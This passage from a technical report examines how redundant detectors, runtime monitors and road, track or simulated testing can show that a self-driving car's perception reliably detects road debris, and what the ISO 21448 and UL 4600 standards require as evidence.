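*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured this correlation for neural networks that classified small images. Two networks trained on the same handwritten letters had a ρ of 0.71. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58, while changing their design or starting values made almost no difference. Penalising shared errors during training brought ρ below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

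In another experiment, five networks each received a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a simple stand-in for different sensors. Their average correlation ρ was about 0.25. The table applies these correlations to two detectors that each miss 1% of hazards.

| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 99.89% |
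| 0.25 | 0.26% | 99.74% |
| 0.58 | 0.58% | 99.42% |

Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results on handwritten characters don't apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Ramos and colleagues' results on the Lost and Found road scenes are closer to the problem. Their stereo test missed 44.6% of objects and their neural network missed 26.2%. If these misses had been independent, the two detectors together would have missed 11.7%, but they missed 15.9%. That gives a ρ of about 0.19 for two very different methods that used the same cameras.

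#### The cost in false alarms

A car that responds when either detector fires also responds to the false alarms of both. The table shows how different rules for combining detectors would perform if each detector missed 1% of hazards, had a false-alarm rate of 5%, and made its mistakes independently.

| The car responds if | Hazards missed | Harmless objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Its only detector fires | 1% | 5% |
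| Either of two fires | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Both of two fire | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three fire | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The two-out-of-three rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single detector. But if a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause common to all three, the rule misses about 0.12% of hazards instead of 0.03%. False alarms can have a common cause too. For example, three generic obstacle detectors may all flag the same crumpled tarp.

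The car could slow gently when one detector flags an object and brake hard only when a second detector flags it too.

### Doers, checkers and monitors

A second system can also check the first instead of doing the same job, as in the *doer/checker* design from Koopman's 2018 slides. The doer is the complex software that normally drives the car, and it may include machine learning. The checker is simpler, conventional software that takes over if the doer is about to leave a set of conditions known to be safe. Because the checker is entirely responsible for safety, engineers must develop it to a higher standard than the doer.

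For debris, the checker's rule might be that the car's stopping distance must never exceed the clear road ahead. If the planner kept the car at 65 mph with an obstacle 90 metres away, the checker would start braking before the gap fell to 85 metres, the stopping distance at that speed. If the rule ignored labels, the checker could brake for a steel ramp that the doer had classified as harmless, but it would also brake for a tarp.

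In a doer/checker design, the checker can't respond to an object missing from its own data. Koopman's slides list this design as a way to validate control and planning software, but have three question marks next to perception software based on machine learning.

#### A lidar monitor

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, designed a lightweight monitor for perception. It makes two checks:

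1. It divides the ground around the car into square cells and marks those where lidar points have hit an obstacle. If the main system reports an object where no cell is occupied, the object is probably false. If a cell is occupied but the main system reports nothing there, it has probably missed something.
2. It compares each object's reported movement with what is physically possible. An object that jumps sideways or speeds up by more than 7 m/s² is probably an error.

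The Intel researchers added errors to correct lists of objects, mostly in simulation. With cells 0.5 metres wide, the monitor detected more than 90% of the errors that placed an object at least 0.7 metres too far away. It also detected sudden speed errors of more than 2 m/s, but detected constant speed errors only above 6 m/s. The lidar check averaged 18 milliseconds on a low-power processor, so it would add little to the stopping distance.

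With real lidar data, recall levelled off at about 90%, because the lidar could not detect objects hidden behind others. The study didn't test how well the monitor catches objects that the main system misses entirely. The researchers had covered that in earlier work.

These checks have other limits with motorway debris. The monitor discards lidar points that it classifies as ground, so if it classifies a strip of tread that way, it won't report the tread as a missed object. Its grid measured 100 by 100 metres around the car. If the car is in the middle, the grid covers about 50 metres ahead, which is enough to stop from about 48 mph. The movement check can't help with a tyre that the main system never detected, because there is no reported movement to check.

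#### Predicting when the detector will fail

Salvi and colleagues' monitor learns rules about when a camera detector is unreliable, rather than looking for missed objects. The rules use the weather, the time of day, the type of road, and the brightness and sharpness of the image. Engineers can read them and decide, for example, not to rely on the detector on certain poorly lit city streets.

The researchers compared it with other monitors on images in which the detector sometimes missed a car in its path. Their results work out as follows:

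| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Share of images with a needless warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 0% | 3% |

The researchers think their monitor didn't improve safety because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. The test included only about a dozen dangerous misses, so the percentages are rough. But the monitor's low rate of needless warnings is of little use if it doesn't warn of dangerous misses. The detector can overlook a ladder even on a well-lit street, so the car can't rule out a miss from good lighting alone.

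### How many encounters a test needs

Engineers can avoid estimating correlations by testing the whole system on real hazards. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. A system that missed exactly 1 in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of achieving that result.

A quick way to calculate this number is to divide 3 by the miss rate. Even a single miss makes the test much longer.

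| Recall to show with 95% confidence | Encounters needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing the test. A system with a true miss rate of 1 in 30,000 would get through 30,000 encounters without a miss only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 285,000.

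If a car meets one hazard every 10,000 miles, it has to drive 300 million miles to meet 30,000 of them. That is more than Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of June 2026. Showing 99.9% recall would take only 30 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now covers in about two months. Either test also needs an independent way to find the hazards the system missed, and labels that are more reliable than the system.

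#### Why frames don't count separately

Suppose a system flags the hazard in every frame of 500 approaches, with 60 frames per approach. Those 500 encounters can show only that the miss rate is below about 0.6%. Counting the 30,000 frames as separate trials would make the system appear to have passed the test for 99.99% recall.

Even separate encounters may not be independent. If a lorry tyre breaks into 20 pieces on one stretch of road, the car sees them all in the same light and against the same tarmac. A tester who drove the car past the same ladder 500 times would learn little about how well it detects other ladders.

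In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) show how much the choice of unit matters. They tested lidar detectors on two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, against limits on the share of detections that were wrong. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, neither dataset had enough units to show that a detector met any of the limits. Their limits were on wrong detections, but the same counting problem applies to misses.

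A result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Patel and Jung chose thresholds on nearby objects or in clear weather, then used them unchanged on distant objects or in rain. Some of these thresholds then let through more wrong detections, counted in frames, than the limit allowed. The others stayed within the limit but rejected most of the correct detections, so a car using them would have ignored most of the vehicles it had found. The area under the ROC curve did not fall in rain, so it did not reveal the problem.

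#### Staged and simulated hazards

Engineers could reach 30,000 encounters much sooner on a test track, for example by driving towards each of 300 objects 100 times. But if the system either always or never detects a given object, the repeat approaches add no information, and a perfect result shows only that the system misses less than about 1% of objects like those 300.

The objects are also not a random sample of real debris, because the engineers chose them. Koopman notes that test tracks and simulations test only what engineers have thought of. If 3% of the hazards on real roads are of kinds nobody staged, a detector with a perfect result on the track could have a recall anywhere from 97% to 100% on real roads.

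Simulation can cheaply produce millions of encounters, but these test only how the system handles simulated objects. HazardNet's network trained on synthetic debris did far worse on real objects, so testing it only on synthetic images would have greatly overestimated its real-world performance.

Staged and simulated tests are better at finding failures than at proving that failures are rare. If a car hits a steel ramp on a test track, engineers learn of a real weakness without endangering the public. They can then vary the speed, angle or lighting to find the cause.

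#### After a software change

Retraining a network can change its response to any object, including those it used to detect, so evidence that the old version missed fewer than one hazard in 10,000 doesn't automatically apply to the new one. This is a serious problem for road tests, because a fleet with Waymo's current mileage would need about 18 months to drive 300 million miles, and its software would probably change several times in that time.

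Engineers can test new software on old recordings. This works fairly well for detection, because the car's later decisions do not change what its sensors had already recorded, but the recordings could be unrepresentative if the car has a new camera or lidar. Recordings also stop being a fair test once engineers have used them to improve the software, so engineers need to set some aside for testing and replace any they later use for improvement.

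### Can testing the parts separately save effort?

Redundancy could make testing much easier. If two detectors fail independently, a system that misses one hazard in 10,000 needs parts that each miss only one in 100. Engineers could show this with about 370 encounters for each detector, or 740 in total, instead of 30,000. (Each test needs 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall.)

Gottschalk and colleagues examined this idea for perception as a whole. They first estimated how much data a direct test would need to show that a self-driving car causes far fewer deaths than human drivers.

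| Assumption or result | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance human drivers cover per death (Germany, 2019) | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Multiplier for statistical confidence | 3 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99% confidence) |
| Required safety relative to human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the tolerated risk allowed for perception | One half | One tenth |
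| **Labelled frames needed** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** |
| Labelling cost per frame | €0.775 | €22.50 |
| **Total labelling cost** | **€1.16 trillion** | **€518,000 trillion** |

The paper's text gives the worst-case cost as €51,800 trillion, but its table and the multiplication both give ten times as much. Even the best case costs a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The researchers acknowledge that several of their assumptions are rough guesses. Software that labels images automatically could cut the cost, but it might make the same mistakes as the detector under test.

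These numbers are far larger than 30,000 encounters, partly because the test covers deaths from every kind of perception error and includes frames of empty road. The researchers kept those frames because fatal crashes have happened in situations that people would not have considered dangerous. Counting only encounters with hazards requires far less labelling, but it relies on someone having found all the hazards.

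The next table shows how many frames engineers would need if they tested two redundant parts separately.

| Test | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system directly | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent parts | 52.2 million | 98.9 billion |
| Two parts with a correlation of 0.01 | 36.9 billion | 494 trillion |

If the detectors are independent, combining them cuts the data needed in the best case by a factor of nearly 29,000, but with a correlation of just 0.01, the factor drops to about 40. The researchers found correlations mostly well above 0.1 in their experiments and concluded that redundancy would reduce the data needed by a factor of ten at most, still leaving an unmanageable amount.

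For debris, too, testing the detectors separately saves fewer encounters if their misses are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, each detector would have to miss fewer than about one hazard in 1,000 for the system to miss fewer than one in 10,000. Testing both detectors would take about 7,500 encounters, a quarter of the 30,000 needed to test the system directly.

Engineers also have to show that the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing it is low enough for the full saving takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy can still make a car safer, but engineers can't prove that it does by multiplying the miss rates of the car's parts.

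### What the safety standards require

Two standards cover this kind of evidence. One is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), which deals with dangers that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a detector works as designed but can't recognise a steel ramp. The standard uses "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's behaviour, not an object on the road.

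ISO 21448 asks developers to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, evaluate how the system responds to them, and improve it where necessary. They have to assess both known and unknown dangerous scenarios, and monitor the system after its release. Two of its terms determine how much evidence is enough:

- An *acceptance criterion* represents the absence of unreasonable risk. One example in the standard is one accident per X km, based on traffic statistics.
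- A *validation target* is a value used to argue that the system meets the criterion. An example is no dangerous behaviour during a test drive of Y hours.

The standard uses X and Y as placeholders, so developers have to supply the numbers. For debris, they might choose a criterion of one injury per billion miles. If a car encounters one hazard every 10,000 miles and each miss has a 1% chance of causing an injury, this criterion requires 99.9% recall. The validation target could then be 3,000 independent encounters without a miss.

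*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that in aviation, system failures that could be catastrophic must happen less than once per billion hours. The paper also finds that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although the standard's definitions of a hazard and a triggering condition depend on the term. Patel and Jung add that the standard refers to "performance targets" for parts of a system, such as a detector, without defining those targets.

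These gaps matter because regulators rely on ISO 21448. According to Putze and colleagues, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety assessors to be competent in the standard, and German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case. It defines a vehicle as safe if the remaining risk is acceptable as set out in that safety case, so developers must also define and justify what "acceptable" means (*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). The standard doesn't set a pass mark for safety (*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, 2024).

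UL 4600 is more specific about the evidence for perception. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a draft of the standard required developers to support their claims with at least a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, but let them decide how to test. Madala and Do explain in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* that, because developers can't foresee everything, both UL 4600 and ISO 21448 focus on showing that unknown situations are rare and on learning from them as they occur.

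Neither standard sets a recall figure. A single figure would not suit every car and road, but leaving the choice to developers lets them pick a lenient target or measure recall in a flattering way, such as per frame or at short range. In 2018, Koopman called for minimum performance standards. For debris, such a standard would have to specify the minimum recall, the distance at which a detection counts, the types of object tested, and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.
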